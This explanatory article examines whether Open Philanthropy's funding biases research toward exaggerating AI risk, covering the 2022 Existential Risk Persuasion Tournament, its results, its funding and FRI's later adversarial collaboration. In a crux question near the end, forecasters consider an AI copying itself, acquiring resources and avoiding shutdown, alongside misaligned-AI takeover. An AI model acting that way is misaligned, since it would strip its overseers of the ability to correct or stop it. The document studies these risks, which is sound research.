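# Open Philanthropy-funded research that reported low AI risk or long timelines

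## The funder, the charge of bias toward alarm, and what would count against it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends more on AI safety than any other philanthropy. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent advanced AI from causing very large-scale harm, including human extinction. Critics say the organisation's money pushes research toward exaggerating this danger. Its defenders point to forecasts, reports and experiments that it also funded in some way. These estimated that the danger was low, predicted that advanced AI was decades away, or found no measurable effect where people had feared one. The strength of this defence depends on who funded which work and when, and on exactly what the critics allege.

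### The funder and its money

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that they chose not to hire their own foundation staff. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a separate project to research causes and recommend grants for them and other donors with similar principles to make. That project became Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts its giving so far at $7 billion.

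Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* says that its mission is unchanged, that Good Ventures plans to keep increasing its giving, and that the organisation wants to work with more outside donors. The organisation also wanted to prevent confusion, because journalists had come to meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI. Outside donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

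It is hard to tell how much of this goes to AI, even though the organisation has a public grants database. Manifund, a much smaller funder, gives the most convenient estimate in its regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of 1 November 2026, the bulletin listed $409 million and 232 grants for 2025, with about $1 billion expected for 2026. Manifund warns that its numbers are often best guesses. The 2025 figure matches the sum of two lines in the database, $324.3 million from the fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so it probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI. It also leaves out some AI money. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is more than the database shows for the whole AI fund.

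The billion for 2026 is an expectation, and Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff post of May 2026, gives a figure for AI alone, with roughly $1 billion in grants expected from Good Ventures by itself. Two months earlier, the chief executive had warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By 1 November the database listed under $300 million across the two funds, though it omitted at least one large grant, of $160 million.

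Most of the organisation's work is outside AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that in July 2026 the organisation announced a gift to global health about as large as its whole expected AI budget for the year. Within AI safety, however, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 funding in Manifund's table, with some double counting. Shortly before it changed its name, the organisation acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and it hoped that others would correct its blind spots.

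### The alarm charge

The press was reporting on this funding by the summer of 2023. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI, through scholarships, prizes, think tanks and YouTube channels.

That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation $15.5 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center's launch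 in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico she feared the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus "speculative science fiction".

Politico also raised a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who then directed the funder's AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz answered that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures donate their equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

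Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has made the charge in the most detail. She has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. In *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published by Techdirt, she argues that AI risk was the movement's real cause from the beginning and that global poverty was its public face. She quotes years of forum posts in which members discuss how to present the two causes.

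Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's best-known figure as a total of more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. In a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she adds $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit, to each of two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million. Between two fifths and three fifths of the sum is therefore that institute's money, so the total does not measure what Open Philanthropy spent.

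David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up her research in November 2025. Roytburg recounts that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and offered a poll as proof: 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The poll doesn't show that, since the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection when he told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss from AI, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. Sacks has since left the White House and launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that raises and spends money on elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

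In a reply to Fortune, which published Roytburg's article, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also "poses some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks, but did not address whether its money distorts research. Mike Levine, another spokesperson, came closer to addressing that question in 2023, when he told Politico that the grantees included many "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks."

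A good deal of the criticism concerns influence: who sits in a Senate office, which harms get attention, whether licensing rules would favour OpenAI and Anthropic. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) belongs here too, with its figure of $336 million for AI safety research as a sign of where resources go. A funder could be guilty on all of these counts and still pay for honest research. Findings can only test a narrower claim, that the money biases research toward exaggerating AI risk, and "the alarm charge" means that claim from here on. (Other critics have accused the funder of the reverse.)

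### Risk, timelines and pace

Someone who says the danger of AI is overblown may mean that a catastrophe is unlikely, that AI capable of causing one is a long way off, or that today's systems are improving more slowly than people claim. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Risk here usually means the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Timelines are estimates of when AI with a given level of ability will exist. Open Philanthropy usually focused on transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Pace is how fast AI's abilities and their effects are growing now, and it is the only one of the three that anyone can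 measure directly.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry to an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran, estimates AI risk separately from timelines. It estimates that if someone builds AGI by 2070, there is about a 6% chance that humanity loses control of such a system and suffers an existential catastrophe as a result, and about a 12% chance once other kinds of AGI-related catastrophe are included. To get the overall probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe through loss of control, a reader multiplies 6% by their own probability that AGI arrives by then, which gives 5.4% if that probability is 90% and 1.8% if it is 30%. A person who is certain that AGI will come in 2030 can accept the 6% as it stands, and so combine a fairly low estimate of risk with a short timeline. Someone else could expect AGI in 2069 and think it almost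 sure to end badly.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in his March 2026 letter that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events better than he had. That is a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but the pace of progress provides little evidence about what will happen once it arrives.

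### How money could bend research

People say that Open Philanthropy "funded" a piece of work when they mean quite different arrangements.

| Funding tie | What it means | Who picks the question | When the money comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work | An employee of the funder does the research | The employee and the funder | Before the result, as salary |
| Commission | The funder asks an outsider to answer a stated question | The funder | Agreed before the result |
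| Project grant | The funder pays for a defined piece of work by a grantee | Usually the grantee, with the funder's approval | Before the result |
| General support | The funder pays an organisation to use the money as it sees fit | The grantee | Before, and not for any one result |
| Prize | The funder rewards finished work | The author, within the contest's terms | After the result |

The distinctions between types of funding are not always clear in practice. The 2023 grants to RAND were for specified topics, like project grants, but RAND's chief executive could spend them at his discretion. A funder awards a prize after seeing the result but announces it beforehand, and entrants know who will judge their work.

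Funding could bias research through any of these ties without corrupting anyone. The simplest way is selection. If the funder picks people who already agree with it, the literature leans toward its views even when each of them reports honestly. There is some evidence of selection by topic. The staff post of May 2026 describes grantmakers who identify a gap in the field and then headhunt a founder to fill it. Project Tailwind, the funder's call for new organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. Selection by opinion is harder to show. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Berger warns in his letter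 against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who slot into the funder's vision.

Funding can also bias research if a grantee who hopes for a renewal shades a conclusion or avoids an awkward question. A second Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes a researcher on AI and biosecurity who complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, ‘Is there risk?’" and who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. This is only one person, whose fear may have been groundless, but even a groundless fear would change what people write. RAND and CSET both told Politico that no funder influences their conclusions, as one would expect them to say whether or not it was true. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. They cannot all achieve this with philanthropic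 money alone when one funder supplies about 70% of it.

The last route is through unpublished results. A team whose experiment finds no statistically significant effect (a null result) may never write it up, and a funder with no interest in the result may never ask for it. This route leaves the least evidence. A critic could look for missing results by checking what each grant produced, but the public list of grants is incomplete.

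A published low estimate shows that nobody suppressed that result. It is weaker evidence about whether the funder favours alarming views when choosing whom to fund, because a funder can back a few sceptics and still mostly fund researchers who expect high risk. Testing for that bias requires knowing what proportion of the researchers it funds are sceptics, which a single case cannot show.

- **What was the funding tie?** An employee's report and a prize-winning essay by a stranger are not the same kind of evidence.
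- **Did the money come before the result?** If it did, the author had something to lose by disappointing the funder, and a reassuring conclusion counts for more against adaptation. Money that came afterwards cannot have bought the result, though it may encourage others to produce more like it.
- **Could the funder influence the result?** It might do so by setting the question, commenting on drafts, or deciding whether the work came out at all.
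- **Did the result contradict what the funder believed at the time?** This is the hardest to answer, because the funder's view has moved and its staff have not all shared it. Berger was sceptical for years that AI work mattered as much as his colleagues thought. He also told Smith how the organisation had argued for it a decade ago: AI risk was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". An estimate of a few per cent would not have contradicted that at all.

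## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his collaborators ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, and published the results in 2023 as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). A group of participants with excellent forecasting records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Open Philanthropy later called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. People who cite the XPT to defend Open Philanthropy often say that the funder paid for it. Open Philanthropy says it did not, although it had ties to the people involved both before and after the tournament.

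### How the tournament worked

Tetlock made his name by showing that experts forecast world events badly. He collected predictions from hundreds of them between 1984 and 2003, and simple extrapolation generally did better. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a much larger contest, and Tetlock's team picked out the forecasters who kept finishing near the top. These "superforecasters" beat teams of intelligence professionals, according to *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research*, a page where the charity Founders Pledge recommends his work to donors. However, their record covers questions that resolve within about two years, so nobody knew whether their skill extended to events in 2100.

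The XPT's 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, worked on the same questions. Some write-ups swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts. The experts specialized in AI, biological threats, climate change, nuclear war or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

The tournament used the term "expert" loosely. The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group had more ties to a community that already worried about AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise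 among the participants he dealt with, though they were only a small fraction of the total.

The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. Over the tournament's four stages, participants began by forecasting alone and later joined teams, where they explained their forecasts in writing and tried to change one another's minds. FRI counts 172 questions, while McCluskey remembers 59. The difference is presumably because a single question could ask for forecasts at several dates.

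The hard part of the tournament was scoring the forecasts. In an ordinary tournament, the organisers wait for the outcome and penalise each forecaster by the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, a method called the Brier score. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 points, and one who gave it 20% loses (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Over many questions, forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities. This method doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because the answer is decades away and, if humanity does go extinct, no forecasters will be left to reward.

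Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams, and members of each team predict the other team's median forecast. If one team's median for extinction by AI is 0.4%, a member of the other team who predicted 0.5% scores well and one who predicted 5% scores badly, and both find out within days. The teams cannot coordinate, so in theory the best way for a forecaster to guess what careful people will conclude is to think the question through carefully and report the result.

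In an earlier randomised experiment by members of the same team, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under the Brier score. But that experiment used questions with checkable answers, unlike the extinction questions. If nearly everybody shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards the people who make it. Karger and his co-authors accept that the method is only a "silver standard", and they recommend treating it warily until there is evidence that it can predict real outcomes.

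FRI paid bonuses to participants who predicted other people's forecasts well and wrote persuasive rationales. It also rewarded accuracy on nearer-term events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

### The estimates

Participants forecast both catastrophe, defined as an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the Black Death killed about 20% of humanity but might not have qualified as a catastrophe, because it took decades.

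| Event by 2100 | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | about 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The 12% is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from a secondary source, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. At least two other figures on that page don't match FRI's. It gives 3.9% where FRI has 3%, and 2.31% where FRI has 2.13%, which looks like a typo.

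FRI noted that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratios were similar, with the experts' estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and about seven times for extinction by nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. The experts were more pessimistic about everything, so the gap is not evidence that they exaggerated AI risk in particular.

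The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI still amounts to roughly 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Both groups made AI a priority when FRI asked where additional resources should go, which gives little support to the view that spending on AI safety is wasted.

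Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one superforecaster's initial forecast was 21.9%.

Answers about timelines depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI", as the tournament defined it, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully or would transform the world to a comparable degree. They gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. FRI also put their forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency into a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050 in 2020 and 2040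 by 2022. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gave a date of about 2090. The superforecasters thus disagreed with what people at Open Philanthropy were saying at the time about both timelines and risk.

It is unclear how reliable these small estimates are. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds ("one in so many") than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among tournament participants because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would be much larger than the difference between 0.38% and 3%. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and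 experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament was meant to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. The experts would contribute knowledge, the superforecasters judgement, and bonuses would encourage both groups to explain their reasoning. After four months, their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI still differed by a factor of nearly eight. FRI reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

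Several participants blame the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one describes a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten their reasoning and had to reread old notes. Another had wanted calls and a chat server, and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the arguments meant to persuade superforecasters stopped partway.

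McCluskey complains that the organisers spread people too thin by asking everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraging them to look at more. He would have dropped most of the questions and focused the debate on when AI becomes dangerous if its goals don't match ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met took recent progress for another round of hype. They had some reason to, since people in the field had promised too much for decades. His one success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey sent him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable. This was probably only one of several objections, and the others never came up.

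A better format might have helped a little, but it probably would not have closed the gap, because FRI later gave a smaller group far more time on AI alone and also saw very little convergence.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, offers a psychological explanation. It argues that perfectly rational people should have changed their views after exchanging evidence for four months, but that real people look for evidence that they were already right, especially when their forecasts can't be proven wrong in their lifetime. In support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

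This fits, but it is weak evidence. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will be harmless until it is very powerful would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and frightening ones for 2100. The finding about other people's views counts more against the worried group, because it suggests that they overestimated how common their own circle's opinions were. It also makes another result somewhat less informative, that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone who did the same and assumed that others agreed would have predicted their forecasts well without knowing anything more about AI.

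Another difficulty was that the two sides agreed about much of what they could check. FRI's report found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. They disagreed about whether such scores show a general intelligence emerging or only a system tuned to a narrow task. No result from the summer of 2022 could have settled that. If the experts' pessimism came partly from a general sense that the world is fragile, as the correlation across risks suggests, arguments about machine learning would not have changed that sense.

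Readers outside the tournament were about as reluctant to change their estimates as its participants. Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. He found the study hard to dismiss because it combined specialists with people with proven records, and with some effort he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He went no lower mainly because of McCluskey's account of the arguments.

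### Who paid

Schukraft (2023), writing for Open Philanthropy in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said that it "did not provide any funding specifically for the XPT". A recruiting notice from spring 2022, before the tournament, supports this. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who called the tournament exciting and mentioned that his organisation had not funded it.

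Other donors paid for the groundwork. Members of Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, funded the 2022 paper in which Karger and his co-authors set out the tournament's design. According to Founders Pledge, Tetlock's team then received further grants for related work, including one from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism. That fund is a likely source of funding for the tournament itself, but Founders Pledge does not explicitly link the fund's grant to the XPT.

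Open Philanthropy had several connections to the tournament. Founders Pledge first recommended Tetlock's research in 2020, based on advice and background research from current and former Open Philanthropy staff, who rated it among the best opportunities for reducing global catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge also discloses that Open Philanthropy had given it several unrelated grants. In the same recruiting notice, Muehlhauser said he expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk, ideally informed by this tournament. Someone who suspects the forecasters of trying to please a funder could cite this endorsement, since it appeared in the notice they answered.

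Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. In December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to FRI, worth $6.3 million over three years, for its future research. FRI published the tournament's results in summer 2023, and Open Philanthropy awarded it a separate $75,000 prize that September.

The XPT's funding ties resemble those of the prizes, with one complication. The $6.3 million grant cannot have influenced the forecasts, which were already complete, but it could have influenced the report. FRI wrote and published its findings while it held this three-year grant from an organisation whose outlook those findings challenged, and it put the superforecasters' low numbers in the first lines of its announcement. This is evidence against the idea that grantees shade their conclusions to please a funder, but only modest evidence, because FRI could publish the experts'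 3% alongside the lower numbers and did not have to choose between them.

The prize is more informative about the funder than about FRI. Schukraft explained that Open Philanthropy remained interested in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants, and believed the XPT results "constitute the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had just run an essay contest for the same purpose, which drew 135 submissions, and it gave FRI more than it gave any winning essay. Its willingness to publicise such a challenge suggests that it did not want only alarming research. Still, the $75,000 prize was about 1% of what it had already committed to FRI, and Open Philanthropy could praise the results without acting on them.

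### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the 172 questions that the institute could check by the middle of 2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on all four AI did much better than the participants had expected.

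| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
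| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they too gave the actual outcome a probability below 50% on every question in the table. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability would have received a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The table also qualifies the earlier finding that the groups barely differed on AI tests. Their central estimates may have been close, but the experts gave surprising outcomes a higher probability.

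The superforecasters' estimate of what it costs to train a leading AI model proved wrong even sooner. Their median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million. Experts had forecast $60 million, the same figure used by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Both groups disagreed more with Epoch about growth, because they expected the boom in spending to fade. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a comparison in FRI's series on the tournament, superforecasters expected spending to rise by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, whereas Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over a decade, growth of 11% a year would not quite triple spending, while growth of 34% would increase it almost nineteenfold.

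The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than the 10,000 tonnes captured that year.

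Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public. Judged individually, however, neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The result resembles what Tetlock had found about experts decades earlier and extends it to superforecasters.

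### What the misses mean for the 0.38%

FRI divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' forecasts of the long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and those forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a broader test of whether the superforecasters' large errors about AI over three years imply that their estimate for 2100 is far too low.

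This weakens the usual argument for believing the 0.38%, which is that superforecasters, despite having no special knowledge of AI, have a record of being right more often than other people. On these tournament questions, they were not right more often than the specialists, and on AI they were further off. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a strong record, estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no earlier catastrophe intervened. They were answering a different question, but it's hard to believe that the wording accounts for the whole difference.

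The result doesn't refute the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk either. They underestimated the pace of AI progress, but their estimate did not rest mainly on slow progress. When FRI asked them how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070, their median rose from 0.38% to 1%, which is still a third of the experts' figure. FRI also asked a few participants again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and they mostly kept their forecasts.

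They may have been wrong to do so. People will have much less time to make AGI safe if it comes in the next few years than if it comes in 2069, and an answer about "by 2070" covers both cases. Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem to have seen some connection, since their estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Alexander calculated that if the superforecasters revised their 2% by the same factor, it would become about 5%, still well below his own estimate.

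The test could also easily have missed a real link between accuracy and views on AI risk. Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI, while others covered topics such as the price of hydrogen. The four AI results in the table were hardly independent, since the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

Waiting longer will help test the forecasts of AI timelines more than the forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters put the risk of AI destroying humanity by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, so they gave survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%. The ratio between these is 1.03, which means that eight decades of survival would barely favour the superforecasters. The evidence will have to come from questions about intermediate steps, the next of which resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to popularise worry about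 superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% probability and the experts gave it 9%.

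## The Forecasting Research Institute's later, funded studies

Open Philanthropy did not pay for the XPT, so the tournament is weak evidence about whether its funding leads researchers to shade their conclusions toward its worries. FRI's studies from 2023 onward are a better test of that charge. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy had supported some planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, but the large grants began with $6.3 million in December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists another $10.08 million over three years, awarded in February 2025. Two smaller grants for particular projects bring the total to about $17.6 million.

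### An eight-week argument about AI

One of the smaller grants paid for a sequel to the XPT. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 project grant to bring together forecasters who disagreed about existential risk from AI and identify the arguments behind their estimates. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* dates the award to March 2023, and the project began on 1 April. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, names Open Philanthropy as the funder. FRI announced the findings in March 2024, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

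In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained themselves well. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. The groups talked on a forum and in fortnightly one-to-one video calls, most of them moderated by FRI staff. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

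Open Philanthropy had several chances to influence the project. Its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group, and FRI then searched more widely. Open Philanthropy staff also recommended reading on AI risk for the sceptics, alongside a series of essays by Karnofsky. Someone from Open Philanthropy answered the sceptics' questions in one of three sessions with outside experts, and Karnofsky commented on the report. If this involvement had any effect, it would have helped the case for worrying about AI risk.

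The table gives the median answers. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than the usual definition.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
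| By 2100, AI outperforms humans mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

FRI chose the participants for their views, so neither the 0.12% nor the 20% shows what informed people in general believe. How the forecasts changed matters more for the alarm charge. After eight weeks of arguments that the funder had helped to choose, the sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which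 the study counts as a catastrophe only if humanity also dies out or collapses.

Two of the sceptics' other answers make them harder to cite as people who think AI is safe. They were as confident as the concerned group that very capable AI would arrive this century, and they gave almost a one in three chance that it would eventually cause severe harm, which included the loss of half the population to AI with the wrong goals, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics spread this risk over a thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

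### Why the evidence due by 2030 would settle so little

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI asked the group for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and chose four for about an hour's work each.

For each of the four, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Their forecast if the event did not happen follows from these estimates, because the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to their current forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower their forecast to 6.2%, their forecast if it doesn't happen must be 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2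 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A question can therefore have a large effect if it comes out one way but a small effect on average. FRI ranked questions by their average effect, and separately by how much closer the answer would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant.

One of the best questions on the second measure was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would be somewhat less worried if years went by without one. Even so, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

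Part of the trouble was that the groups were unsure about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about research on giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress at many tasks, which take up much of the public argument, hardly mattered to either group. So if forecasters underestimate the pace of AI, as they did in the XPT, that does little to show which side is right about risk. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is because people trust their peers' reasoning, though conformity would produce much the same result.

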